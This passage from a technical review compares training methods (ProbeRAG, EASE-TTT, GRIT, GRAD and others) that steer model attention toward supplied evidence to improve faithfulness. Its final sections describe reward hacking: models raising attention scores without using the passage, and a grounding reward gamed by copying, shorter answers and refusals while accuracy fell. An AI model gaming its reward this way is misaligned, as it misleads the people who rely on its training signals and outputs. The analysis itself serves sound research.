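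On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, answers from Llama and Qwen overlapped more with the reference answers, while answers from Mistral overlapped less. This overlap does not measure whether a passage supports the answer.

REFO achieved most of its improvement without the attention factor. On NQ-Swap, the training loop alone raised Llama from 73.5% to 90.1%, Qwen from 79.4% to 84.8% and Mistral from 67.8% to 87.8%. SSFO's simpler training had already brought Qwen and Mistral, but not Llama, to within about one percentage point of those scores.

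Even these gains over the untrained models may be slightly off. The two papers list identical scores for the untrained models on these tests, to two decimal places, but report different temperatures, which control how random the models' answers are (0.7 for SSFO and 0.1 for REFO). The REFO paper probably reused the earlier scores. This would not affect the comparison between REFO and Att-REFO, which used the same temperature.

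### Faster early progress and the missing controls

Wang and colleagues emphasize how quickly models improve with the attention factor. They tracked each model's average score on NQ-Swap, NQ-Open and MemoTrap over the five rounds, and report better early results and faster convergence with the factor. In the table, only Qwen had a higher final average with the factor (79.1) than without it (76.7). Llama averaged 86.4 with it and 87.4 without it, and Mistral averaged 73.6 with it and 78.2 without it.

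Early progress could be faster even if attention is not the right signal, because raising R to a power above 1 increases the average factor multiplying β. If half the examples had R = 1.1 and half had R = 0.9, the average of R^k with k = 7 would be 1.21, making β 21% higher on average. Running ordinary DPO with a uniformly larger β would show whether that increase alone speeds up training.

Shuffling the ratios across examples would be an even more informative control, because it would keep the same spread of weights but break their connection to attention. If the shuffled version did as well, the benefit would come from uneven weighting in general. A negative k would test the opposite policy by giving the most weight to examples where the model attends least to the passage. Weighting by answer length or by the scorer's estimate of faithfulness would show whether attention adds anything to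 simpler signals. The paper reports none of these comparisons.

It would also help to know whether Att-REFO raises attention to the passage more than REFO does. The rise from 0.45 to 0.75 is for the REFO model, which suggests that attention had already increased without the factor. If Att-REFO had a higher lookback ratio than REFO but no better answers, that would be evidence against training on the ratio. If its ratio was no higher, the experiment would provide little evidence about the effects of greater attention, because the factor would not have increased attention.

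REFO gives little support to the claim that this use of attention reliably improves faithfulness, because it reports one score per test and the wins are split almost evenly. The factor may still help some models, since Qwen's gains are consistent and several are large.

### Weighting individual words

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method, AttentionPO, which uses attention to weight the tokens within an answer. Ordinary DPO instead gives every token's log-probability ratio the same weight.

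1. Before training, the model sees both answers and judges which is better, replying with a single letter.
2. The method records how much attention that letter's position gives to each token of the two answers, averaged over the heads of the last layer. It repeats this with the answers in the opposite order and averages the results.
3. It scales the weights to sum to 1 within each answer and resets the first token's weight to the average, since that token is often an attention sink.
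4. In the DPO loss, it multiplies each token's log-probability ratio by its weight aₜ and by the answer's length.

In a four-token answer with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the tokens count 0.4, 0.8, 2.4 and 0.4 times as much as in ordinary DPO. The weights come from the original model and stay fixed, so no gradient passes through them and training cannot reward the model for changing its attention. In the instruction-tuned model tested, the tokens with the most weight included "Yes", "No" and parts of words such as "doesn't".

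With Llama 3 8B Instruct, AttentionPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 60.8% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, compared with 49.0% for ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts, AttentionPO scored 52.1% and DPO scored 54.0%. Neither test measures faithfulness to a passage, and AttentionPO uses the model's attention to the candidate answers, not to the supplied context.

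Huang and colleagues ran a comparison that REFO lacks, replacing attention with another source of weights. They asked the model to divide each answer into parts and rate the importance of each part from 1 to 5. Many of the ratings were unusable, which left about 10,000 of the 60,000 training examples, so they trained on those for five passes instead of one. This version scored 58.0% on AlpacaEval, a little below AttentionPO, and 61.4% on Arena-Hard, well above it. Weighting by the model's stated ratings therefore gave much of the same benefit as weighting by attention.

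## Losses that pull attention toward marked evidence

Attention-DPO uses attention to decide how much each training example counts. A more direct approach is to mark the evidence in the context and penalize the model during training when it attends elsewhere. The loss then usually has the form

L = L_text + λ · L_attn,

where L_text is the ordinary loss on the words of the answer, L_attn measures how far the attention weights are from the marked evidence, and λ sets the strength of the attention term.

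### Supervised attention from 2016 to 2019

Researchers first tried using a loss to guide attention in machine translation. In 2016, neural translation systems were mostly recurrent networks with a single attention mechanism, which spread its weights over the source sentence for each word of the translation. Older statistical tools matched words with their translations more accurately than this attention did, so researchers used the tools' output as training targets for the attention weights.

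Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016), in *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation*, penalized attention weights for differing from the word matches between a source sentence and its translation. On one Chinese-to-English test, this raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 35.59 to 36.95. They also tried training the part of the network that computes attention first, then freezing it while the rest learned to translate. The attention matched the words slightly better than it had without supervision, but BLEU fell to 28.59. The frozen part also produced the vectors that represent the source sentence, and these had probably become easy to match but not very useful for translation.

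In *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016) gained an average of 2.2 BLEU points when training on 1.8 million sentence pairs and about 5 points when training on 30,000. Supervising attention with marked evidence seems to help most when there are few training examples.

In *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019) report the clearest null result, in which a loss moved attention as intended without improving the output. They supervised one attention head and left the others free. The error rate of the word matches fell from 54.8% to 25.8%, but BLEU stayed at 33.1 from German to English and went from 28.7 to 28.5 from English to German. With better targets, the error rate fell to 16.4% and BLEU still hardly changed. They mainly wanted accurate word matches, and they supervised only one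 head so that the model could rely on the others for translation.

In text classification, people supplied the marks. *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016) trained a model on sentences that people had marked as important, and describes this as a form of supervised attention. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, applied an attention loss to sentences that express a relation between two things. People had marked the words that expressed the relation, such as "hurt" in a sentence about socialized medicine hurting Medicare. The loss raised scores on four tasks by 4.9 to 8.3 points, and marks on just 100 examples gave a gain of about 2.5 points. Training the model to predict the marks as a separate task raised scores by only 0.6 to 4.7 points, so the extra information in the marks does not explain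 all of the benefit.

The word "faithful" in that title refers to attention that reflects what the model relies on, not to answers that the context supports. To test this, Zhong and colleagues replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and found the word whose replacement most affected the model's confidence. They then counted how many words someone would have to check, from most to least attention, to find it. In one collection of texts, training reduced the count from 8.5 to 2.0 when the model was right. In the other, the count was 17 even after training, and the attention was a worse guide than random weights. Scores improved in both collections, so an attention loss can improve a model's predictions without making its attention a reliable sign of what it uses.

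People may not notice when trained attention is a poor guide. In the collection where it was, they still preferred it to untrained attention about twice as often as the reverse. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) also found that human judges rated explanations from supervised attention more highly.

### Choices in designing an attention loss

Three recent methods apply attention losses to language models. ProbeRAG, from *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), marks statements that conflict with the model's parametric knowledge. *EASE-TTT* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks the parts of a long text that seem relevant to the question. *CAT* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses another language model to mark which words each word of an answer depends on.

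| | ProbeRAG | EASE-TTT | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the marks | Classifier on the model's hidden states | How much a passage helps predict the question | Another language model, guided by human examples |
| Attention supervised | Last layer, all heads | Layer 14, averaged over heads | Average of all layers and heads |
| Tokens that attend | Marked tokens and everything after them | Last token of the question | Tokens that predict a word with marked causes |
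| Strength | λ = 0.1 | Attention loss only | Falls with each pass through the data |
| Penalty for excess | No | Yes | No |
| What the tests measure | Faithfulness under conflict | Accuracy | Accuracy |

The choice of heads matters because a model can satisfy the loss with heads that pass on little content. Picking the heads that attend most to the evidence does not fully solve this problem. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) proves that a head can give the relevant document more attention than another head does and still be worse at distinguishing it from irrelevant ones. For example, a head that gives 0.4 to the relevant document and 0.5 to an irrelevant one is worse at this than a head that gives them 0.2 and 0.01.

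A designer also has to decide where attention should go when the context contains no evidence, since the attention weights must still sum to 1. *AttnComp* (2025) trains an attention layer to select relevant documents, and adds a loss term that directs attention to the instruction when none of the documents are relevant. Without that training, the layer gave fairly high attention to irrelevant text.

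The shape of the penalty determines how much attention is enough. For each word with marked causes, CAT compares the average attention C on the marked tokens with the average attention N on the other tokens. Its loss is

L_attn = Σ max(0, α − C/N), summed over those words.

If α is 2 and the marked tokens already get three times as much attention as the others on average, CAT's loss is zero. CAT therefore stops increasing attention to the marked tokens once it reaches the required ratio. ProbeRAG keeps increasing it, while EASE-TTT lowers it if it exceeds a target.

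### ProbeRAG

ProbeRAG prepares the context in two steps before training the model on it.

1. GPT-4o splits the context into statements that each contain one fact. A small separate model turns these statements and the question into vectors, and the method keeps the ten statements most similar to the question.
2. The language model processes each statement. A probe, which is a small classifier with three layers, predicts from the hidden state whether the statement conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge. The method puts special markers around the statements that do.
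3. Fine-tuning on 13,500 ConFiQA examples, with an attention term in the loss, teaches the model to attend to the marked statements.

The researchers trained the probe on 1,000 examples from MQuAKE, a dataset that pairs real facts with altered versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right 97% of the time on MQuAKE and 82% to 88% of the time on FaithEval, ConFiQA and SQuAD.

The attention loss averages over a set P of token pairs. Each pair consists of a marked token j and a token i at the same position or later, and aᵢⱼ is the attention that i gives to j:

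L_attn = (1/|P|) Σ (1 − aᵢⱼ), over all pairs (i, j) in P.

The full loss is (1 − λ) · L_text + λ · L_attn.

The attention loss can never get close to zero when there are many marked tokens, because the weights of a head sum to 1. Suppose a later token gives 50 marked tokens a total attention mass of m. The average of 1 − aᵢⱼ over those tokens is 1 − m/50, which is 1 if the head gives the evidence no attention and 0.98 if it gives the evidence all of its attention. With λ = 0.1, moving all of the head's attention to the evidence would reduce the full loss at that position by 0.002. With ten marked tokens, the reduction would be 0.01, so the loss has a stronger effect when the evidence is short.

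The loss keeps falling until the evidence has all the attention, so it never penalizes too much attention to the evidence. It also weights all marked tokens equally, so attention to a comma inside a marked statement counts as much as attention to "Taiwan". And because P includes the attention marked tokens give to themselves and to one another, the loss can fall without any more information reaching the answer.

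### Results with and without the attention term

The table shows exact-match scores for each model before training, after fine-tuning without the attention term, and after training with the full method. The SQuAD questions are paired with altered passages.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval | 53.1 → 50.9 → 64.4 | 23.8 → 54.2 → 61.6 | 37.7 → 57.6 → 62.9 |
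| ConFiQA, one step | 49.0 → 86.4 → 91.7 | 64.2 → 88.5 → 94.3 | 44.0 → 77.4 → 93.7 |
| ConFiQA, several steps, one false fact | 41.3 → 81.0 → 87.0 | 55.1 → 84.3 → 89.0 | 21.5 → 81.8 → 88.2 |
| ConFiQA, several steps, all false | 22.5 → 80.4 → 87.7 | 50.2 → 84.8 → 89.7 | 12.5 → 86.1 → 89.7 |
| SQuAD | 46.0 → 40.2 → 53.3 | 44.9 → 51.5 → 55.7 | 37.5 → 49.8 → 53.6 |

With these three models, ProbeRAG had the highest exact-match score on every test except SQuAD with Qwen3, where AdaCAD, a decoding method, scored 67.4. ProbeRAG did less well with Qwen2.5 7B, scoring 48.9 on FaithEval compared with 53.9 for CANOE, a reinforcement learning method.

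The middle score in each cell matters most for judging the attention term. It comes from a version that the appendix calls "w/o Fine-Tuning" but describes as standard fine-tuning with only the attention term removed. The scores fit that description, since pruning and markers alone are unlikely to explain Llama's rise from 22.5 to 80.4 on the hardest ConFiQA questions.

Adding the attention term improved all 15 scores, by 3.6 to 16.3 points. On FaithEval, Llama's F1 rose from 61.5 to 74.4. The gains are much more consistent than those from Attention-DPO, and they come from tests of faithfulness under conflict, including two test sets not used in fine-tuning. This is the strongest evidence so far that training on attention can make answers more faithful.

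Ordinary fine-tuning on ConFiQA lowered Llama's FaithEval and SQuAD scores, but adding the attention term raised them above their original levels. The term may have helped by keeping the model from learning habits that work only on ConFiQA.

The gain depends on accurate marks. When a random classifier chose which statements to mark, Llama's F1 was 60.3, slightly below the 61.7 it scored with no marks. F1 was 74.4 when the standard probe chose the marks and 76.3 with a larger probe trained on more data. The gain therefore does not come merely from adding an attention term to the loss or from giving the text loss slightly less weight. This agrees with the steering experiments, in which emphasizing the evidence helped and emphasizing function words mostly did not.

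However, the probe also places the markers when the model answers new questions, so the models being compared differ in their prompts as well as their training. Markers alone raised an untrained model's exact-match score from 38.1 to 55.4, while removing them from ProbeRAG lowered its score from 85.9 to 71.4. The trained model has evidently learned in part to follow marked text, and depends on the probe to mark it.

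### How strong the attention term should be

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* also reports accuracy and attention to the conflicting statements at ten values of λ.

| λ | Llama accuracy | Llama attention | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 attention | Mistral accuracy | Mistral attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 55.2% | 0.020 | 51.2% | 0.115 | 63.1% | 0.070 |
| 0.1 | 64.4% | 0.105 | 60.4% | 0.022 | 66.3% | 0.193 |
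| 0.2 | 63.2% | 0.188 | 57.3% | 0.195 | 59.8% | 0.203 |
| 0.3 | 63.5% | 0.231 | 63.9% | 0.283 | 55.9% | 0.211 |
| 0.4 | 55.4% | 0.331 | 49.5% | 0.415 | 61.1% | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 0.442 | 44.3% | 0.390 | 53.8% | 0.463 |
| 0.6 | 33.3% | 0.464 | 43.0% | 0.381 | 28.9% | 0.543 |
| 0.7 | 20.1% | 0.483 | 15.3% | 0.474 | 17.1% | 0.549 |
| 0.8 | 21.4% | 0.481 | 21.1% | 0.444 | 11.7% | 0.459 |
| 0.9 | 21.0% | 0.464 | 20.7% | 0.457 | 19.4% | 0.538 |

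Attention rises as intended with λ, the strength of the loss, and levels off at around 0.5. Accuracy improves at low λ, peaking at 0.1 for Llama and Mistral and at 0.3 for Qwen3, then falls sharply. Between λ = 0.3 and 0.7, Llama's attention to the conflicting statements doubled while its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 20.1%.

Two results fit the overall pattern poorly. At λ = 0.1, Qwen3's attention to the conflicting statements fell from 0.115 to 0.022 while its accuracy rose by 9.2 points. Unless the attention figure is a misprint, more attention cannot explain that gain. Mistral did better with the attention term than without it only at λ = 0.1, by just 3.2 points.

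That difference may be within the noise. The table does not name its test set, but Llama's accuracy at λ = 0.1 is the same as its exact-match score on FaithEval. If all the figures are from FaithEval, the row for λ = 0 should match the scores after ordinary fine-tuning in the earlier table, but they differ by 3.0 to 5.5 points.

The collapse to about 20% accuracy at high λ means that the attention loss damaged the model. A model that learned nothing from the text loss should stay near its untrained score, which for Llama on FaithEval was 53.1%. The researchers suggest that the model also needs to attend to the question and to other parts of the context. AutoPASTA emphasized key sentences very strongly without such damage, perhaps because it steered only heads that had improved answers in practice, whereas ProbeRAG's loss acts on every head in the last layer. Part of the collapse could also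 come from ProbeRAG's formula, which reduces the weight of the text loss as it increases the weight of the attention loss. The attention loss has one-ninth the weight of the text loss at λ = 0.1 and nine times its weight at λ = 0.9.

A similar test on document images also favors a low weight on the attention loss. *Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval* (2025) trains a search model to match another model's attention and reports the best results with this loss weighted at λ = 0.1. It attributes this to noise in the target attention, which the search model would learn if the loss were weighted more heavily.

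### EASE-TTT

EASE-TTT, from June 2026, is for small models that fail to find the answer in a long text. It trains the model separately on each question at the time of answering, a technique called test-time training. The correct answer is unknown at that point, so the loss uses only attention.

1. The method splits the text into chunks of about 512 tokens, preferably at points where the next token is hard to predict.
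2. It scores each chunk by how much easier the question becomes to predict when the chunk comes before it, and selects the best four.
3. It sets a target for attention over the context. The selected chunks share a mass of 0.6 evenly among their tokens, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.4.
4. It takes 15 training steps to move the model's attention toward this target. Only low-rank adapters on the query matrices change.
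5. The adapted model answers the question from the full original text.

Queries affect only the attention weights, so any improvement has to come from a change in where the model attends. With ProbeRAG's fine-tuning, an improvement might come from other changes in the model.

The loss compares the target π with the actual attention a from the last token of the question, averaged over the heads in one layer and scaled to sum to 1 over the context:

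L_attn = Σ πᵢ log(πᵢ / aᵢ), over all context tokens i.

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. If attention is spread evenly within the evidence and evenly outside it, and the evidence has a mass of m, the formula becomes

L_attn = 0.6 log(0.6/m) + 0.4 log(0.4/(1 − m)).

In a context of 1,000 tokens with 100 evidence tokens, perfectly even attention puts a mass of m = 0.1 on the evidence, and the loss is 0.6 log 6 + 0.4 log(4/9), or about 0.75 nats. The loss is zero at m = 0.6 and about 0.31 nats at m = 0.9. At m = 0.99 it is about 1.17 nats, more than for even attention, which ignores the evidence marks altogether. The loss therefore penalizes excess attention to the evidence, unlike ProbeRAG's.

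The KL loss also pushes hardest when a head gives the evidence almost no attention, where ProbeRAG's loss has almost no effect. For a single head, raising the attention scores of all n evidence tokens equally changes ProbeRAG's loss at a rate of −m(1 − m)/n and the KL loss at a rate of m − 0.6. With m = 0.01 and n = 100, these rates are about −0.0001 and −0.59.

The even target penalizes attention that is concentrated on the most relevant evidence. Suppose the attention puts 0.5 on the single word that answers the question, 0.1 in total spread evenly over the other 99 evidence tokens, and 0.4 spread evenly over everything else. The total mass on the evidence matches the target exactly, but the loss is 1.03 nats, more than for perfectly even attention. Averaging over heads reduces this problem, since individual heads can still focus on one word if others spread their attention.

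Yuan and colleagues tested the method on six question-answering datasets from LongBench. They compared it with ordinary answering from the full text and with query-only test-time training (qTTT), which also adapts the query matrices but does so by training the model to predict random stretches of the text.

| Model | Full text | qTTT | EASE-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 19.5 | 22.4 | 23.6 |
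| Qwen3 1.7B | 25.0 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.7 | 25.3 | 25.8 |

EASE-TTT has the highest average for every model, but its advantage with Llama comes from one dataset, MultiFieldQA, where it scored 45.6 and qTTT scored 40.8. On the other five datasets, qTTT averaged slightly higher.

To find out what the attention loss itself adds, the researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B on the same selected chunks with ordinary next-token prediction.

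| Test | Full text | Next-token prediction on selected chunks | Attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 30.4 | 30.5 | 36.6 |
| QASPER | 29.9 | 37.0 | 39.2 |
| MultiFieldQA | 39.1 | 43.7 | 44.6 |

The attention loss did better on all three datasets, by up to 6.1 points on HotpotQA. But on QASPER and MultiFieldQA, next-token prediction accounted for most of the gain over the full text, even though it gives the model no signal about where to find the answer.

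How the method selects evidence seems to matter less. Replacing the prediction-based score with BM25, a standard keyword search, lowered results by only 0.1 to 0.8 points. The researchers did not test randomly chosen chunks, so it is less certain here than for ProbeRAG that the loss must direct attention to the right text.

Supervising a middle layer of Qwen3 1.7B worked better than supervising one of the earliest layers or the last. The default, layer 14, is halfway through the 28 layers of both Qwen models but near the end of Llama 3.2 1B's 16, which could be why Llama gained so little over qTTT. ProbeRAG got its gains by supervising the last layer, so the best layer may depend on the task, or ProbeRAG might do better with a different one.

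All three models have fewer than two billion parameters, and Yuan and colleagues note that larger models may already use long contexts better. Their tests measure accuracy on unaltered texts, so they do not show whether the method would make a model follow a passage that contradicts its parametric knowledge.

*Retrieval from Within* (2026) uses a similar target, dividing the probability evenly among the chunks that contain the evidence. But it freezes the part of the model that generates the answer and trains only a few added parameters that select chunks, so the training can improve how the model finds evidence but not how it uses it.

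### When examples cannot show which words matter

CAT addresses a different problem, misleading shortcuts in the training data. Han and colleagues created the Spurious Token Game, a test in which a model predicts a person's cancer risk from a list of attributes. In one example, body weight affects the risk and clothing size does not, but the two always rise and fall together in the training data, so a model can learn to use either. In a second set of test questions, they no longer do.

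After ordinary fine-tuning, models gave about equal attention to both kinds of attribute. With the relevant attributes marked, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the changed questions rose from 64.5% to 90.5% in one version of the game, and Qwen2.5 1.5B's rose from 25.4% to 55.9% in a harder version. These are the best cases. The average gain was 5.76% across all versions of the game and 1.56% on ordinary mathematics and reasoning tasks.

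The game shows why an attention loss might help with faithfulness. When a passage agrees with parametric knowledge, the correct answer does not show which source the model should use, just as the risk figure does not show whether weight or clothing size matters. Marking the evidence resolves this ambiguity, but altering the passages might also resolve it without an attention loss. The marks also give CAT information that the ordinary fine-tuning lacked. CAT was not tested on knowledge conflicts.

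### Computing costs

An attention loss can use a lot of memory because training has to keep the attention weights. Fast implementations of attention avoid storing the full table of weights, which has one row and one column for each token. For a text of 8,000 tokens, the table has 64 million entries per head. A layer with 32 heads has about two billion entries, which take up roughly 4 gigabytes at two bytes each. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the memory needed.

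The time and memory the loss requires depend heavily on which tokens' attention it supervises. Liu and colleagues measured the same time per training step, about 3.0 seconds, with and without the loss, because their recurrent network already computed one small set of weights per word. Garg and colleagues had to halve their batch size to fit their transformer into memory. EASE-TTT supervises the attention of a single token, so it needs only one row of the attention table per head, or 32,768 weights for its longest texts. *OISD* (2026), a reinforcement learning method that trains an earlier layer to attend like the last one, computes the loss for only a sample of the generated tokens. For each, it compares the two layers' attention only to nearby tokens and to others spaced regularly through the text.

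An attention loss adds no computation when the trained model writes an answer, but finding the evidence may. ProbeRAG has to split every new context into statements and run them through the model before it can answer. Splitting the text with Llama 3 8B instead of GPT-4o removes the need for an outside service, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match score on FaithEval from 64.4 to 59.5.

EASE-TTT has to train again for every question. On three datasets with Qwen3 1.7B, it averaged 9.1 seconds per question, compared with 6.7 for qTTT. Nearly all of the difference came from HotpotQA, where EASE-TTT took 13.8 seconds and qTTT took 8.0, and MultiFieldQA, where they took 7.9 and 6.4. EASE-TTT's average peak memory was lower, at 8.6 gigabytes compared with 10.1.

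## Attention rewards in reinforcement learning and the shortcuts they may invite

The losses above specify where the model should attend on each training example. In reinforcement learning, researchers can instead make attention part of each answer's score. The main examples are vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their supplied context is an image, split into patches and turned into tokens. Attention mass and entropy work the same way over image tokens as over a passage, but results for images may not carry over to text.

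Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a reward function gives each answer a score R. The answer's advantage is

A = (R − mean R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group.

Training makes every token of an answer more probable if the answer's advantage A is positive and less probable if A is negative. If two of four answers score 1 and the other two score 0, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1.

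GRPO treats the attention scores as fixed numbers, so no gradient passes from them through the attention weights. The model learns to write the words that came with high attention. This may lead it to attend more, but it can also raise its score by writing differently. *Look Again, Think Slowly* reports that attention to the image falls quickly as an answer gets longer, so shorter answers could earn more reward without using the image any better.

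### Simple attention rewards

To counter that decline, *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) rewards a model for keeping its attention on the image after writing several tokens. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) rewards attention to a marked region of the image, measured only at the 30% of tokens where the model is least certain what to write.

Rewarding attention to the image as a whole seems to achieve little. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), a model trained this way averaged 51.8% on six tests, compared with 51.6% for ordinary GRPO. The average rose to 56.0% with a different reward, which interrupts the model's reasoning at random points and checks whether the model can tell true statements about the image from false ones. This measures what the model perceives, regardless of where it attends. The researchers designed the second reward themselves and may have tuned it more carefully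 than the attention reward.

In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) rewarded models for attending to the parts of an image that are not white background, whether or not their answers were correct. When they added this reward to one for correct formatting, Gemma 4 E2B's accuracy on physics problems was 5.3% instead of 7.1%, and Molmo2-O 7B's stayed at 4.5%. When they added it to rewards for formatting and correctness, Gemma's accuracy was 17.1% instead of 18.3%, and Molmo's was 9.7% instead of 8.5%. These last two differences are within one standard deviation across training runs.

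### GRIT

A model can answer correctly even when it misreads the evidence. In *GRIT*, Cho, Bae and colleagues (2026) describe a model that correctly named health care as the largest industry in an infographic but misread every percentage in it. They examined 150 correct answers to questions that required reasoning about text-heavy images, and found such misreadings in 35.3%. The misread tokens attended less to the image than other tokens did, and spread that attention more widely.

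Their method measures attention in only five of the model's 784 heads, which it selects as follows.

1. It runs the model on 1,000 examples and keeps the 50 heads that give the image the most attention.
2. It measures how much each head's focus moves as the model writes: div = (1/T) Σ (1 − cos(aₜ, ā)). Here aₜ is the head's attention over the image at token t, ā is its average over all T tokens, and cos is cosine similarity.
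3. It keeps the five heads with the highest values. A head that attends to the same place at every token scores zero.

For each answer, the method averages the attention mass M on the image and the entropy E of that attention, and computes s = log M − log E. Doubling the mass therefore raises s as much as halving the entropy. It then converts s to z, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's mean. The attention reward is

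R_attn = σ(z) · c,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. An answer one standard deviation above the mean gets 0.73 if it is correct, and one that far below gets 0.27. The total reward adds one point for a correct answer and one for the right format.

The factor c is a correctness gate, so a wrong answer in the right format always scores 1. Without it, a wrong answer with an attention reward of 0.9 would score 1.9, almost as much as a correct answer with an attention reward of 0.1. If most answers in the group were wrong, 1.9 could be above the group's average, and training would then reinforce the wrong answer.

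The gate has no effect when every answer in the group is correct. If the answers also all have the right format, the attention reward alone determines their advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes those advantages about as large as the ones that normally separate right answers from wrong ones.

GRIT also uses attention to decide which tokens to learn from. In each correct answer, it finds the half of the tokens that attend least to the image, and leaves the higher-entropy half of those out of the update. It never leaves out punctuation, mathematical operators or formatting tags. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. DAPO is a variant of GRPO. GRIT-Bench consists of written passages and tables turned into images, so it is fairly close to answering from a supplied text.

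| Training | OCR-Reasoning | GRIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 66.0% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 63.9% |
| DAPO | 19.6% | 64.7% |
| DAPO, leaving out random tokens | 19.5% | 62.4% |
| DAPO, leaving out tokens chosen by attention | 24.0% | 74.9% |
| The same, with the attention reward | 25.5% | 77.7% |

The attention reward added 1.5 and 2.8 points, much less than the 4.5 and 10.2 points from leaving out suspect tokens. Most of GRIT's gain therefore comes from using attention to filter the training signal, not from rewarding more attention. Cho and colleagues did not test the reward without the filter. The full method also raised the share of reasoning steps that agreed with the source text from 77.6% to 83.5%, so the improvement was not limited to final answers.

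### Copying the attention of the best answer

In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards affect attention too indirectly because they act only through the words the model writes. Their method, GRAD, adds an attention term to the GRPO loss, and gradients pass through this term.

1. The model writes eight answers to the same question about an image. The one with the highest reward becomes the target, with ties going to the shortest.
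2. For each answer, GRAD averages the last layer's attention over all heads and answer tokens, and scales it to sum to 1 over the image.
3. For each answer with a negative advantage A, it adds |A| · JS(p, p*) to the loss. Here p is that answer's attention, p* is the target's, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them.

Because of the scaling in the second step, a model can reduce this loss only by moving its attention within the image, not by attending more to the image as a whole. This rules out one shortcut, but it also means GRAD does not directly correct a model that attends too little to the image.

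GRAD raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average over seven tests from 57.0 with GRPO to 59.5. The researchers tested variations on the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B.

| Training | Strength of attention term | Layers supervised | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.0 |
| GRPO | – | – | 46.5 |
| GRAD | 0.2 | Last | 47.9 |
| GRAD | 1 | Last | 49.4 |
| GRAD | 5 | Last | 47.0 |
| GRAD | 1 | Top 4 | 46.5 |
| GRAD | 1 | Top 8 | 47.3 |
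| GRAD | 1 | Top 16 | 44.3 |
| GRAD with a penalty outside the support set | 1 | Last | 48.3 |

The support set in the last row is the smallest group of image tokens that receives about half of the target answer's attention. The penalty grows with the attention a weaker answer gives to the rest of the image. Adding it to the alignment term lowered the average by 1.1 points, possibly because the two conflict. A weaker answer whose attention matched the target's exactly would still have about half of it outside the set, and the penalty would push it to concentrate further. Yang and colleagues did not test the penalty alone, so the result does not show which term works better.

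Supervising more layers removed most or all of the gain, and with 16 layers the model was barely better than before training. These figures come from single training runs. The figure for a strength of 0.2 may be an error, because its scores on five of the seven tests are identical to those of a variant that aligned attention to all tokens and not just the image.

In that variant, using a random answer as the target lowered the average from 47.9 to 45.5, below plain GRPO, so the target has to come from a good answer. GRAD treats an answer as good if it is correct, but the misreadings that Cho and colleagues found were all in correct answers. Some of GRAD's targets therefore probably direct attention to the wrong place.

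### Raising attention without using the passage

In an ordinary model, attention can predict whether evidence is used, because the heads that retrieve evidence have to attend to it. Rewarding attention can make it a less reliable predictor, because training then favors any change that raises attention. Suppose a head's attention to the passage rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the passage's value vectors shrink to a quarter of their length. The passage's contribution to the head's output stays the same, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 × 1, so the model relies on the passage no more than before.

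A model could also earn the reward by attending more in heads whose output later layers don't use, or to parts of the passage that don't matter for the question. Researchers have already trained models whose attention weights are misleading about which tokens the models use.

There is less evidence that this happens by accident. Accuracy collapsed at high attention in ProbeRAG's strength sweep, which looks like a broken link between attention and accuracy, but the strong loss may instead have damaged the model.

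### What happens when a support score becomes the reward

Shortcuts are better documented for a reward that does not involve attention. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to write long answers from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a separate checking model judged to be supported by the passages.

Copying is an easy way to raise this score. On one set of questions, ASQA, the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied. If sᶜ is the share of copied sentences that are supported, sᵃ the same share for the model's own sentences, and ρ the proportion of sentences that are copied, then the reward is

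R = sᵃ + ρ(sᶜ − sᵃ).

With sᶜ = 0.96 and sᵃ = 0.85, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.7 raises R from 0.894 to 0.927, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable. The table shows how training changed Qwen3.5-9B's answers on ASQA. A sentence is empty if the question alone supports it.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
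| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, penalty for moving far from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum by making the model copy more and write much less. Each penalty limited copying but led to more refusals and emptier sentences. In all three cases the reward rose while the answers contained fewer of the correct facts.

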